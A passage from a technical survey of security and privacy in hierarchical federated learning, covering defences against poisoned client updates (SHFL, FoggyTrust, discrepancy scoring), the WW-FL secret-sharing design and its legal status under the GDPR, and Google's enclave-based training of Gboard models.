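| Median in each group, then average at the root | 3 | All in one group |

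A hierarchy of medians is thus weaker against attackers who can choose their groups. Thirty attackers assigned to groups at random would control only about three of the 20 groups on average, and 40 attackers spread evenly, two to a group, would control none. The random shuffling of groups in the protocol by Del Pozzo and colleagues therefore has a second benefit, although they designed the protocol for clients that do not lie.

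Ten malicious group servers can control the median at the root without help from clients, however carefully the honest servers filter their own groups. Each malicious server reduces the number of clients the attackers must compromise by three. Even without an attack, if three of the 20 groups have unusual data, the median at the root may reflect little of what was learned from that data.

### Filters at both layers

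Practical filters limit the influence of outlying updates in several ways. A trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. Multi-Krum compares whole updates, adds up each one's distances to its nearest neighbours, and keeps the updates with the smallest totals. Norm bounding shrinks any update larger than a set size.

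Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2024), in *SHFL*, combined a filter at the group servers with another at the root:

1. Each group server measures the distance between every client's model and the current global model.
2. It removes the clients with the largest distances, up to the number of attackers it expects in its group.
3. It picks the clients that will train at random from those that remain. With ten clients, three suspected attackers and a participation rate of 30 per cent, it would pick three of the remaining seven.
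4. The root server measures how far each group's model is from the global model, and gives more weight to groups that are close to it and have more data.

The random choice in step 3 prevents the same few clients from dominating just because their data are typical. Across 28 scenarios with the same three image collections, SHFL reduced the effect of poisoning on accuracy by up to 31 per cent compared with plain averaging, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean. The tests covered only untargeted attacks by clients, so they do not show whether SHFL would stop a backdoor.

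Someone also has to estimate how many attackers each group contains. If the estimate is three and a group has five, two get through. Under the distance rule, a client that returns the global model unchanged has a distance of zero and looks perfectly trustworthy, although it contributes nothing. A group server could do the same to keep its clients' learning out of the global model, and the root server would give it extra weight.

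Alqattan's thesis describes several defences against poisoning in two-level systems of this kind that predate SHFL, which Tavallaie and colleagues describe as the first. In one, the group server compares each client's model with the group's previous model and drops the client if the two differ too much. Another, FlexibleFL, compares the participants' models with one another and reduces the influence of those unlike the rest. A third, RoHFL, is for road vehicles that report through roadside units. It shrinks oversized updates and scores both the vehicles and the units, so it also defends against a compromised group server. All three judge whether an update is suspicious by its direction, measured by cosine similarity.

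### Clean data at every group server

Comparing clients with one another fails if most of them are attackers, and comparing them with the global model fails if that model is already corrupted. FLTrust, an earlier method for a single server, avoids both problems by having the server train on a small set of clean examples and use the result as a reference. *FoggyTrust* gives every group server its own set of examples and applies FLTrust's scoring rule within each group.

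Let $g_0$ be the group server's own update and $g_i$ the update from client $i$. The client's trust score is

$$T_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Updates with a negative cosine get a score of zero. The group server then stretches or shrinks every client's update to the length of its own and takes a weighted average:

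$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i T_i} \sum_i T_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i$$

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the group server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Client | Sends | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 50) | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| 3 | (−30, −40) | 0 | Ignored |

The group's update is (2.18, 3.91). Client 2 gains nothing by sending an update ten times too long, and client 3, which pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, has no influence. The root server then combines the groups' updates with a plain average or with a method that corrects for differences between groups, such as SCAFFOLD, which adds correction terms to the clients' local training.

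The main experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, divided into ten groups. Half of each client's images came from one class, and clients with the same main class formed a group. Each group server had 100 clean examples with the same mix of classes. The attackers flipped labels, sent updates designed to defeat Krum or trimmed mean, or planted a backdoor and scaled up the update that contained it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

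| Attack | FLTrust (one reference set) | FoggyTrust, plain average at the root | FoggyTrust with SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Designed against Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% | 49.2% |
| Designed against trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% | 52.3% |
| Scaled backdoor | 50.4% | 52.1% | 55.6% |

FoggyTrust beat FLTrust by 16 to 20 points against the two specially designed attacks. FLTrust may distrust honest clients and let some attackers through because its reference set covers all ten classes, which is a poor match for a client whose data is mostly from one class. FoggyTrust's reference set matches the group, which makes the score more reliable. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the two methods were usually within a few points of each other, but against the scaled backdoor both were far better than no defence. Under plain averaging, that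 attack succeeded every time on MNIST and cut accuracy to 9.8 per cent. With FoggyTrust, it succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time and accuracy stayed at 96.0 per cent.

FoggyTrust had ten times as much clean data as FLTrust in this comparison, because each of its ten group servers held 100 examples and FLTrust's single server held 100. When the experimenters divided 100 examples among the ten group servers, FoggyTrust's accuracy on MNIST without an attack fell from 96.3 to 78.8 per cent, while FLTrust reached 95.2 per cent with the same amount of clean data. The extra data, as well as the layout, may therefore have contributed to FoggyTrust's gains on CIFAR-10. An operator who adds groups also has to collect more clean examples.

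On CIFAR-10, FoggyTrust did worse than FLTrust only against label flipping. Updates from wrongly labelled data still look like normal updates, so the cosine test has trouble recognising them. A few wrong scores also affect the result more in a group of ten clients than they would among 100.

Grouping clients by their main class gave FoggyTrust nearly ideal conditions. A more realistic test used wildlife photographs and 30 clients, six of them malicious, grouped by region into the Karoo semi-desert, the Kruger savanna and the Serengeti grassland. Under the attack on trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8 to 43.0 per cent, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.6 to 60.3 per cent. Yet plain averaging with no defence did better than either, with or without an attack. Pictures from the same region vary with weather, time of day and camera position, so even a local reference set may not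 represent its clients well. Training also lasted only 200 rounds, compared with 1,500 or more in the other tests, so it is unclear whether plain averaging would have stayed ahead with longer training.

### The power that filters give to group servers

FoggyTrust protects the model from clients by requiring more trust in the group server. The group server has to read every update, choose the clean examples and calculate the scores, none of which the root server sees. A dishonest group server could choose examples that make honest clients look malicious, and someone who corrupted its 100 reference examples would control the filter for the whole group. All the attackers in the experiments were clients, so the results do not show what happens when a group server is dishonest.

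Like HierFAVG, the basic version of FoggyTrust has no filter at the root, so a false group average can shift the global model. A second trust score at the root could limit the damage, but it would need a reference set that represents every group, which FoggyTrust was meant to avoid.

Limiting what clients send can reduce an attacker's power without requiring a reference set. *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* builds on a design in which each client sends only one bit per parameter, indicating whether it should go up or down, and the group server takes a majority vote. A client therefore cannot gain extra influence by exaggerating its update. However, three attackers in a group of five can still decide every vote, and a dishonest group server can report any outcome.

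### Detecting bad group servers by comparing their models

Alqattan, Snasel and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of deep learning under adversarial attacks in hierarchical federated learning*, looked for signs of attack in the differences between group servers' models. They argue that one measure is not enough, because an attacker can craft a model that looks normal by that measure and abnormal by another. Their Model Discrepancy Score therefore combines four, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

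- the difference in direction, from cosine similarity
- the straight-line distance between the models
- the lack of correlation between their parameters
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions

The score for a pair of models is the root mean square of the four values:

$$S = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\left(m_1^2 + m_2^2 + m_3^2 + m_4^2\right)}$$

Values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 give a score of 0.5, slightly above their plain average of 0.45, because squaring gives large differences more weight.

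Two of the measures are poorly suited to the task. The correlation measure is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation. A model and its negative have a correlation of −1, so this measure rates them as identical and misses sign flipping. Jensen–Shannon divergence requires probabilities, which cannot be negative, but the formula in Alqattan's thesis applies it directly to model parameters, which can be negative.

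In the thesis's experiments, twenty group servers sat in four regions, with five in each. Ten were malicious, either because they flipped signs themselves or because their clients were malicious. In one scenario the malicious servers filled two regions. In the other, five were in the first region, three in the second, two in the third and none in the fourth. After the first root round, a standard clustering method sorted the servers into two clusters by their scores. The table shows how clearly the clusters separated, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap. Each range covers the three datasets and, for the attack columns, all four attacks.

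| System | No attack | Two regions fully malicious | Malicious servers spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level | 0.36–0.55 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.73–0.94 |
| Four-level | 0.57–0.60 | 0.72–0.93 | 0.56–0.74 |

In the three-level system, clustering separated honest servers from malicious ones well in both scenarios. In the four-level system, some malicious servers were clustered with honest ones when the malicious servers were spread out. The upper group server averages all the models in its region and sends the result back, so honest and malicious servers in a mixed region become more alike. The separation between them was then sometimes no clearer than in a system with no attack.

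The experiments also undermine a common assumption behind filters, that honest models resemble one another more than malicious ones do. Under random label flipping in the three-level system, models in fully malicious regions were more alike than models in honest regions. The average discrepancy across all servers was also lower during attacks than without them, because the malicious models drifted in the same direction. An operator who took a low discrepancy score as a sign of health would therefore have been misled during an attack.

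Even if the clustering method separated honest and malicious servers perfectly, the root server would not know which cluster was malicious. The method always produces two clusters, even when every server is honest, and with ten servers in each, a majority vote cannot identify the malicious one. The root server would need outside evidence, such as clean data of its own. The attackers in these tests also never changed their behaviour to avoid detection, as the thesis acknowledges, but real attackers probably would.

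## WW-FL: regional groups whose servers each hold only part of the data

A client that trains its own copy of a model can send any update, and a filter that catches bad updates usually needs access to the good ones too. *WW-FL* (Marx, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by moving training off the clients.

WW-FL, short for "worldwide federated learning", has the usual three layers, but each group has a set of servers instead of one, and so does the root. Clients split their training data into secret shares, which look random on their own, and send different shares to different servers in their group. Those servers train a model together by multi-party computation. The root servers then average the groups' models without reading them. (Marx and colleagues call the two kinds of set "MPC clusters" and "global servers".)

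The training data therefore leaves the device, although no server receives it in readable form.

### Splitting a number into shares

Suppose a client holds the number 42 and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The client picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 77, and sends it to the first group server. It sends the second server 42 − 77 = −35, which wraps around to 66. The shares add up to 143, which wraps around to 42. Neither server can work out 42 alone, because each share is equally likely to be any number in that range, whatever the client's number is.

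The servers can add secret numbers without contacting each other. If a second client splits 9 into 30 and 80, the first server adds 77 and 30 to get 6, and the second adds 66 and 80 to get 45. Their results add up to 51, which is 42 + 9.

Multiplication is harder, and training a neural network involves a great deal of it. The WW-FL prototype runs on CrypTen, Meta's software for multi-party computation, which uses a third machine called a helper. Suppose the two servers hold shares of $x = 6$ and $y = 7$. The helper picks two random numbers, $a = 20$ and $b = 50$, multiplies them to get $c = 1{,}000$, or 91 after wrapping around, and gives each server a share of all three. The servers tell each other only enough to learn $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$. They can then compute shares of

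$$xy = c + db + ea + de$$

Here $d$ is −14 and $e$ is −43, so the right-hand side is 91 − 700 − 860 + 602 = −867, which wraps around to 42. The servers learn nothing from the differences, because $a$ and $b$ are random and the servers use them only once. But the helper knows $a$, so it could work out $x$ if either server told it $d$. Clients therefore have to trust that the helper does not collude with either server.

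### A full round

Before training, the owner of the starting model splits it into shares for the root servers. Each round then has six steps:

1. Each root server splits its share of the global model again and sends the pieces to the servers of every group.
2. Each group's servers pick some of their clients at random.
3. The chosen clients split their data and send the shares to their group's servers. They can then go offline, and may bring more data in a later round.
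4. The group's servers train the model on the combined data, which can include shares from earlier rounds.
5. They split their shares of the trained model and send the pieces to the root servers.
6. The root servers average the groups' models and keep the result in shares.

In step 1, suppose that one model parameter is 42 and the two root servers hold shares of 77 and 66, which add up to 42 modulo 101. The first root server splits 77 into 10 and 67, and the second splits 66 into 90 and 77. One group server receives 10 and 90 and adds them to get 100. The other receives 67 and 77 and adds them to get 43, again modulo 101. The new shares, 100 and 43, still add up to 42, and no machine has had to reconstruct the parameter.

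This way of passing on shares also lets each group use its own protocol. Marx and colleagues describe a system with three different groups:

| Servers in the group | Who can read its data | Protection if one server lies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both servers together | None |
| 3 | Any two together | None |
| 4 | Any two together | The protocol withstands it |

In the larger groups, the servers hold overlapping shares. With three servers, the first holds shares 1 and 2, the second holds 2 and 3, and the third holds 3 and 1, so any two servers together hold all three shares. Marx and colleagues generally assume that the servers of a group do not all collude, but these two protocols need a stricter assumption, so adding servers does not automatically make a group harder to corrupt.

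### Who can read, alter or stop the training

| Party | Clients' data | Group models | Global model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own | None | None, only answers to its queries |
| One group server | None | None | None |
| Colluding servers of one group | All data from that group | Their own group's | Yes |
| One root server | None | None | None |
| All root servers colluding | None directly | All | Yes |

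The global model is only as private as the weakest group, because every group receives it in shares at the start of each round. If ten groups and the root each had an independent 1 per cent chance of containing enough colluding servers to read the global model, the chance of it being exposed would be about 10.5 per cent. Data from the other groups would stay hidden, apart from whatever can be inferred from the model.

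A client that wants to use the finished model splits its query into shares, and its group's servers compute the answer without being able to read it or the query. The root servers can also reveal the whole model to an approved organisation. Someone who sends enough queries might be able to copy the model from its answers, so Marx and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or adding noise.

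The prototype assumes that its servers are honest-but-curious. As with masked sums, a malicious server could alter its share without the other server noticing. Other protocols can detect such changes, but Marx and colleagues did not test them in WW-FL. They argue that even honest-but-curious protocols make one known attack harder, in which a single root server secretly leaves out some clients' updates to isolate one person's contribution. With several root servers, the omission can be detected if at least one server is honest.

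WW-FL is more vulnerable to breakdowns than a hierarchy of single servers. If one server in a pair fails, the other's shares are useless. Ten groups, each with two servers and a helper, plus two root servers, make 32 machines. If each machine were up 99 per cent of the time and a round needed all of them, training could run only 72.5 per cent of the time. A hierarchy of ten single group servers and one root has 11 machines and could run 89.5 per cent of the time.

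### Why the data may leave the device

Marx and colleagues justify moving the data with the idea of a trust zone, an area such as a country or legal jurisdiction where people are willing to share data. In their example, a person splits data among the police, a court and a private company in the same jurisdiction. Nobody has to trust any one of the three completely, and the raw data never leaves the jurisdiction.

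The main use case for WW-FL is a consortium of three companies that wants to train a model for medical diagnosis. The companies could run one multi-party computation themselves, but some countries forbid patient data from leaving, and the computing load would be enormous. Ordinary federated learning would leave the data in place but give the model to every client, and the companies want to keep it private. Regional groups let the data stay in its country and keep the model private. They also suit weak devices, which only have to upload data.

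Marx and colleagues expect people to accept this arrangement because the data stays within their trust zone, but the paper's experiments do not test whether they would.

The trust zone also covers only the raw data. The group's trained model is split into shares and sent to root servers that may be on other continents. In *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) and the Spanish data protection authority warn that a trained model can retain personal data. If the records cannot lawfully be sent abroad, someone would therefore have to check whether the model can be.

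If all of a group's servers are in one jurisdiction, a single government might be able to order every one of them to hand over its share. Spreading the servers across several countries would make this harder, but shares of the raw data would then cross borders, which the trust zone is meant to prevent.

### If a client distrusts its group

A client that distrusts its group's servers can propose a new group with a partner that provides a server the client trusts not to collude. A group needs several fast servers and enough clients to train on, so a hospital association might manage this, but the owner of a single phone probably couldn't. For most individuals, the realistic alternative is not to take part.

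A trusted member of the consortium that is allowed to see the global model can instead train it on its own machines and send shares of the update directly to the root servers. Its data then stays on those machines, but the member regains the ability to send any update it likes.

A new group can also endanger everyone else, because someone who controlled all its servers could read the global model and send back any model they chose. Somebody has to vet new groups before they join, and whoever does so gains considerable power over the system.

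### What the privacy costs

Marx and colleagues tested WW-FL with 1,000 clients, each holding 200 images, in ten groups of 100. Each group picked ten clients per round. They timed one private training round for LeNet on handwritten digits. The two servers and a helper machine were in the same Amazon data-centre zone, with artificial delays to imitate a longer distance.

Training within one group took 315 seconds, slightly more than the "less than 5 minutes" in the paper's introduction. The same training on unprotected data took 0.07 seconds, so protecting the data made training about 4,500 times slower. The two servers also exchanged 5.28 gigabytes. Averaging the ten groups' models took 0.023 seconds, because it doesn't require multiplying secret numbers together.

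At that speed, 500 rounds take almost 44 hours and 26 terabytes of communication. A single set of servers handling all the clients would need about 438 hours. The hierarchy makes the work practical by letting ten groups train at once, but it needs ten times as many servers. Clients do little by comparison, and in this test each would upload an average of 3.3 megabytes over the whole run.

The accuracy tests used a simulation that reproduces the rounding errors of multi-party computation without the encryption. These errors changed accuracy by only about 0.1 per cent. The table compares WW-FL with ordinary federated learning after 500 rounds, using separate tests that left out these errors. For CIFAR-10, Marx and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet9.

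| Dataset | Ordinary federated learning | WW-FL |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.72% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.95% | 85.68% |

Marx and colleagues attribute the gain to combining the data of ten clients, which allows training on batches of 80 images instead of 8. They also raised the learning rate tenfold, following a common rule for larger batches, though a WW-FL group takes the same 125 training steps per round as a client in the ordinary system. They did not test ordinary federated learning at a higher learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 20-point gap comes from combining the data.

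The images were also distributed at random, so every group had a similar mix. Data from real regions would differ, and the regions' models could then diverge during the 125 steps between root averages.

Homomorphic encryption can hide the model without relying on servers not to collude. Marx and colleagues estimate that Hercules, a leading system of this kind, would take 1.86 times as long as WW-FL for a somewhat simpler network. It also needs about 49 gigabytes of storage for ten clients, while WW-FL needs 3.4 gigabytes for 1,000. The estimate is rough because it scales up published results from smaller tests.

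### Poisoned data in a system that hides everything

WW-FL clients never hold the model, so they cannot reverse its sign or scale up an update as attackers did in earlier experiments. They can still send wrongly labelled data. Marx and colleagues simulated four such attacks, with 1, 10 or 20 per cent of clients malicious. In the strongest attack, the malicious clients train a model on their own data and give each image the label to which this model gives the lowest probability.

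When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, this attack sometimes pushed ordinary federated learning below 30 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also lowered WW-FL's accuracy, especially when the attackers were concentrated in a few groups, but never below that of ordinary federated learning. Marx and colleagues conclude that WW-FL does not strictly need a filter against poisoned data.

That conclusion assumes an honest majority of clients in every group. In a longer version of the paper, Marx, Wehrle and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption and packed the attackers into as few groups as possible. With 20 per cent of clients malicious, the attackers could fill two of the ten groups. Accuracy then fluctuated under every method of combining the models, and only FLTrust produced a model comparable to those in the other tests. Marx and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic, since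 an attacker would have to corrupt most of a country's clients. Gaining a majority would be easier in a small group, or in a new one the attacker had set up.

WW-FL can run filters on the groups' models without anyone reading them, which removes the usual conflict between filtering and secrecy. However, the filters are slow because comparing numbers is slow under multi-party computation. The table lists the time and communication needed to combine ten LeNet models at the root, with network delays typical of links between continents.

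| Method | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.023 seconds | None |
| Trimmed mean | 327 seconds | 1,022 MB |
| Trimmed mean on 100 sampled parameters | 558 seconds | 12 MB |
| FLTrust | 1,713 seconds | 5,329 MB |

Marx and colleagues devised the sampled version, which looks at 100 random parameters, counts how often each group's value is among the highest or lowest, and drops the groups with the highest counts. It exchanges far less data than the standard version but takes longer because the servers have to wait for more messages. In the tests it was about as effective as the standard version, and more effective when attackers were concentrated in a few groups.

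The sampled filter dropped four of the ten models in every round, whether or not anyone was attacking. This did little harm when all groups had similar data. But if each group were a country, the filter could repeatedly exclude the countries with the most unusual data, and since the models are hidden, nobody could inspect them to check whether the exclusion was justified.

### Who would run the servers

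Marx and colleagues suggest non-profit partnerships in which organisations that distrust one another place their servers in the same data centre to get the fast connections the servers need. Government bodies without their own infrastructure could rent cloud machines with hardware protection.

Both proposals put several servers in one place, which again exposes them all to a single intruder. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, raises the same concern in *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*. It advises organisations to guard against collusion with access controls, audit logs and strong contracts, particularly when they share infrastructure. It also describes a hybrid arrangement where an organisation runs one server and an outside company runs the other. A hospital network could use this to ensure that nobody reads its data without involving its own server.

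The ICO also points out that nobody can see the inputs during the computation, so participants need other ways to check them, such as validation rules or contracts that require accurate data. In WW-FL, an operator therefore cannot open a suspicious client's images and look at the labels.

The helper also needs an owner. It never receives training data, but it could read everything with the help of one server, so letting the owner of either server run it would defeat the purpose of splitting the data.

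### Who is legally responsible

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), responsibility depends mainly on who makes the decisions. *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, by the French regulator CNIL, defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Organisations that decide together are joint controllers, and CNIL gives the example of hospitals that choose a common federated learning protocol. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and, according to CNIL's *AI system development*, may act only on the controller's instructions. The *France* entry in Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that CNIL's June 2025 guidance bases these roles on who actually makes the decisions, not on what the contract calls the parties.

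In the medical example, the three companies would probably be controllers, because they decide to build the model and choose the system. A hospital that contributes records is already responsible for them, and it could become a joint controller if it helps design the project. A group server's operator might be a processor if it only follows instructions, or a joint controller if it helps decide which data to use and how long to keep it. The root servers' operators might also be processors or joint controllers if the models count as personal data.

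According to the EDPS paper, a decentralised design does not exempt anyone from data protection law. The controller must judge case by case whether updates and models contain personal data, and the paper lists multi-party computation among the possible safeguards. But it does not divide responsibility between clients, group operators and root operators, and it is a technical briefing, not official EDPS policy. Much of its case for federated learning also depends on raw data staying where it is, which does not happen in WW-FL.

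The operators' duties also depend on whether a secret share is personal data. In *Data Protection Law and Multi-Party Computation*, Treiber, Müllmann and colleagues (2022) argue that a share is personal data for the sender, who can restore the original, but anonymous data for a recipient who cannot get the other shares. Data protection law does not apply to anonymous data. If the protocol assumes honest-but-curious servers, as the WW-FL prototype does, Treiber and colleagues say that organisational safeguards or independent certification should ensure that the servers follow the protocol.

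An Estonian project from 2015, described in the UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023), provides some precedent for this view. The project linked 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records. The country's data protection agency examined the system and found that it processed no personal data. A later EU-funded study concluded that the decision could also stand under the GDPR.

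The operators may still be responsible for the data even if their shares are anonymous. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2020) cites rulings by the EU's highest court that organisations can be joint controllers without access to the data. It also argues that shares remain personal data for any party with a lawful way to obtain the rest. A contract that forbids the servers from pooling their shares, and gives no operator the right to demand the others' shares, therefore protects clients and strengthens the operators' claim that they hold no personal data.

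In *Secure multi-party computation*, a 2025 blog post for the EDPS, Wiewiórowski asks who the controller is when no one can see the data. He treats the question as open and says data protection authorities are working towards clearer guidance.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties. *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024) concludes that clients and servers naturally share legal responsibility in federated learning, and describes ways to shift it to the server operator. Shifting responsibility might be easier in WW-FL because clients only supply data and the servers do all the training.

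Splitting personal data into shares and sending them out needs a legal basis, even if the shares are anonymous once they arrive. Private companies often rely on the person's consent. Treiber and colleagues note that public authorities usually cannot, because people may not feel free to refuse. A group run by the police and a court would probably need a law that permits the processing, even if its clients trusted it.

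The operators also have to agree on who handles people's requests to delete their data. In a two-server group, either server can make the data permanently unreadable by deleting its own share. With three servers and overlapping shares, at least two have to delete theirs. Deleting shares does not remove what the model has already learned from the data.

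## Google's enclave-based system: a central server that outsiders can check

WW-FL reduces the need to trust a single server by dividing its work among several organisations. In Google's system for its Gboard keyboard, one company still runs the server, but the sensitive work happens inside enclaves, and outsiders can check which programs may run there.

Eichner and colleagues proposed the design in 2024. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes its first use on Gboard, finding commonly typed words missing from the keyboard's dictionary. The system found 3,600 such words in Indonesian in two days, whereas the previous method needed weeks because each phone added its own noise. Against a server that looked at individual reports, the previous method guaranteed only an $\varepsilon$ of 10 per phone per day, which means that one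 phone's data for a day could change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 22,000. The new guarantee limits this factor to 3 for a week of one phone's data.

That system only counted words. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now trains Gboard's language models in the same way.

### One upload from phone to model

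1. Engineers write the training program and place it in an access policy, which also lists the fingerprints of the software that may run it. Any change to a program changes its fingerprint. Google publishes the policy in a public log.
2. A phone selects training examples and downloads the policy and an encryption key. The key comes from a key service that runs inside enclaves.
3. The phone checks that the key is genuine and that the log contains both the policy and the key service's software. It then encrypts its examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them. Its part is now over.
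4. When enough uploads have arrived, Google starts a root enclave. The key service compares the enclave's software with the policy and releases the decryption keys only if they match.
5. The root enclave runs the training program and shares the heavy computation among worker enclaves, after checking their software too. It adds noise for differential privacy.
6. The root enclave releases the noisy model, which Google can test and send to phones.

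The root and worker enclaves form two layers under one owner, like the servers in Google's 2019 system. Unlike those servers, a worker enclave must prove which program it is running before it receives any data.

The policy can also limit the privacy loss. In a sample policy from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if the loss would exceed a set maximum.

Google can keep some of the code secret by loading settings, or its own method of processing each person's data, while the program runs. Eichner and colleagues explain that this leaves the differential privacy guarantee intact if the secret code handles one person's data at a time and retains nothing afterwards. Code that processed many people's data at once could replace all of it with copies of one person's, and the noise would then be far too small to hide that person. Auditors therefore have to check that the public program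 enforces these limits on the secret code.

### What attestation proves

In the 2019 system, only the phones had to prove that they were genuine. Attestation now also works in the other direction.

When an enclave starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the first piece of software it loads, which Google made small enough for one expert to read in full. That software then fingerprints the next layer, and so on up to the application. The processor signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report also covers the enclave's public key, so a phone can verify that only that enclave can read data encrypted with that key.

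A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show what the program does, so Google publishes the source code and build instructions. Anyone can compile the code and check that the result has the fingerprint in the report.

A phone checks only the key service. The key service then checks the root enclave, which checks the workers. The phone can therefore upload its data before the training enclaves have started.

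The public log, Rekor, prevents Google from showing auditors one policy and sending selected phones another. An independent non-profit organisation runs it, entries can't disappear without leaving evidence, and phones refuse any policy without proof that it was logged. But the log does not screen out bad policies. If Google signed and published a policy with too little noise, phones could accept it, and the protection would depend on someone reading the entry and objecting. Eichner and colleagues point out that phones could also require a signature from an independent auditor, but Google's production system did not require one when they revised their paper in March 2025.

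### How the key service survives a crash

A key service can become a single point of failure. Van Overveldt and Ramage note that if the service ran in one enclave and that enclave crashed, all the data it protected would be lost, because nobody else has the keys.

Google therefore runs copies of the service in several enclaves. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain that the copies stay in agreement through Raft, a standard protocol that makes a change final once a majority of the machines have recorded it. With five machines, for example, any two could fail and the other three would still have every key.

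The service keeps the keys in memory rather than on disk, together with its records of how often each program has used the data. An operator who could restore yesterday's records could run the same analysis again with fresh noise, and averaging 100 such runs would cut the noise to a tenth. Restarting all the machines to wipe the records also destroys the keys.

This protection makes a large failure more disruptive. A crash in the 2019 system lost a few minutes of work at most. If a majority of the key service's machines failed together, days of uploads could become unreadable, and phones would have to send their data again.

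The root enclave can fail more safely. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and saves encrypted recovery data after every round. If the root enclave crashes during round 206, a new one may resume after any round from 200 to 205. It may not go back further, because it would then release the round 200 model again with different noise.

Deletion is harder to guarantee. The service erases each key after its expiry date, but an enclave has no trusted clock of its own. It relies on the time that Google's machines report, although it never lets that time run backwards. Phones reject a key whose dates don't fit the current time, but after the upload an operator could report a false time and keep the data usable for longer. Cheu and colleagues therefore describe the time limit as a best effort that outsiders can't verify.

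### Coverage, speed and privacy

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on a Japanese language model. Both runs had 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions each.

| | Earlier system | Enclave system |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that contributed | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time spent collecting from devices | 38 days | About 6 days |
| Average uses per contributing device | 2.3 | 1.1 |

The averages in the last row are the 19.5 million contributions divided by the number of devices. In the earlier run, 35.5 million devices were available at some point, but 20.5 million of them never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never completed it. The server also tended to choose devices that were available often or when few others were. The enclave system used every upload that arrived before training began. Phones still had to be charging and on wi-fi, which remains a source of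 bias.

Collecting the data first also reduces the noise that training needs, because the root enclave can count the uploads and spread their use evenly. The next table covers an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 contributions per round.

| | Earlier system | Enclave system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds in which one device took part | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two uses of a device | 561 | 1,822 |
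| Noise needed for the same privacy loss | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The 11.8 million uploads had to fill 32.5 million places, an average of 2.75 each, so the lowest possible limit was three uses per device. In the earlier system, the server could use only the phones that were available.

Google then tested an English model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the experiment. The new model's privacy loss was 0.215 zCDP, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, after an adjustment to put both on the same noise method. zCDP measures total privacy loss, and lower is better. By a standard conversion, with $\delta$ at $10^{-10}$, these figures correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of at most about 4.7 and 8.3. One device's data could therefore change the probability of a result by a factor of roughly 100 with the new model, compared with 4,000 with the old one. This is a large improvement,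 but a factor of 100 is still a fairly loose limit.

Training took three weeks instead of two months, with less privacy loss and similar quality. The live test found no meaningful change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the keyboard's suggestions, although Daly and colleagues claim better accuracy in their summary. They tried only one configuration per model, so further tuning might improve accuracy.

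Most of these gains come from having all the data on the server before training starts. A central server without enclaves could schedule the data just as well, but users would have to trust the operator's account of how it treated their data. Users of earlier Gboard models already had to trust Google in this way about the noise. In 2024, Daly and colleagues reported that Google had launched more than thirty of these models with differential privacy guarantees that assumed the server added the noise as claimed.

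### Raw examples may leave the phone

In Google's new system, phones send encrypted training examples instead of updates, and the enclaves do the training. Phones therefore no longer need the memory and processing power to train a model. So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, and larger ones may need enclaves that include graphics processors.

Google's enclave-based system does not meet the older definition of federated learning, which Google researchers helped to write in 2019, because that definition requires each client's raw data to stay where it is. In 2024, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition that allows the computation to take place anywhere, as long as clients keep control over their data, the programs that may use it and the way those programs anonymise it.

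How much control phone owners have is debatable. The 2024 paper's goal was for people to choose which programs to accept, or to let an organisation they trust choose for them. In the 2026 system, owners can opt out and anyone can read the policies, but Google's software on the phone, not the owner, accepts the programs. Google also decides what to train, when to start, how many rounds to run and whether to release the model. It can see which uploads each round uses, but not what they contain.

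Moving the examples also makes a failure more harmful, because someone who broke into the enclaves could read what people had typed rather than only updates.

As in WW-FL, a malicious phone can still send false examples but can no longer send arbitrary updates. Daly and colleagues did not test an attack with false examples.

### Who has to be trusted

| Party | What users rely on it to do |
|---|---|
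| Chip manufacturer | Build sound enclaves, protect its signing keys and not collude with Google |
| Reviewers of the code | Find mistakes in the published programs, including the key service |
| Operator of the log | Keep every entry and not issue false proofs |
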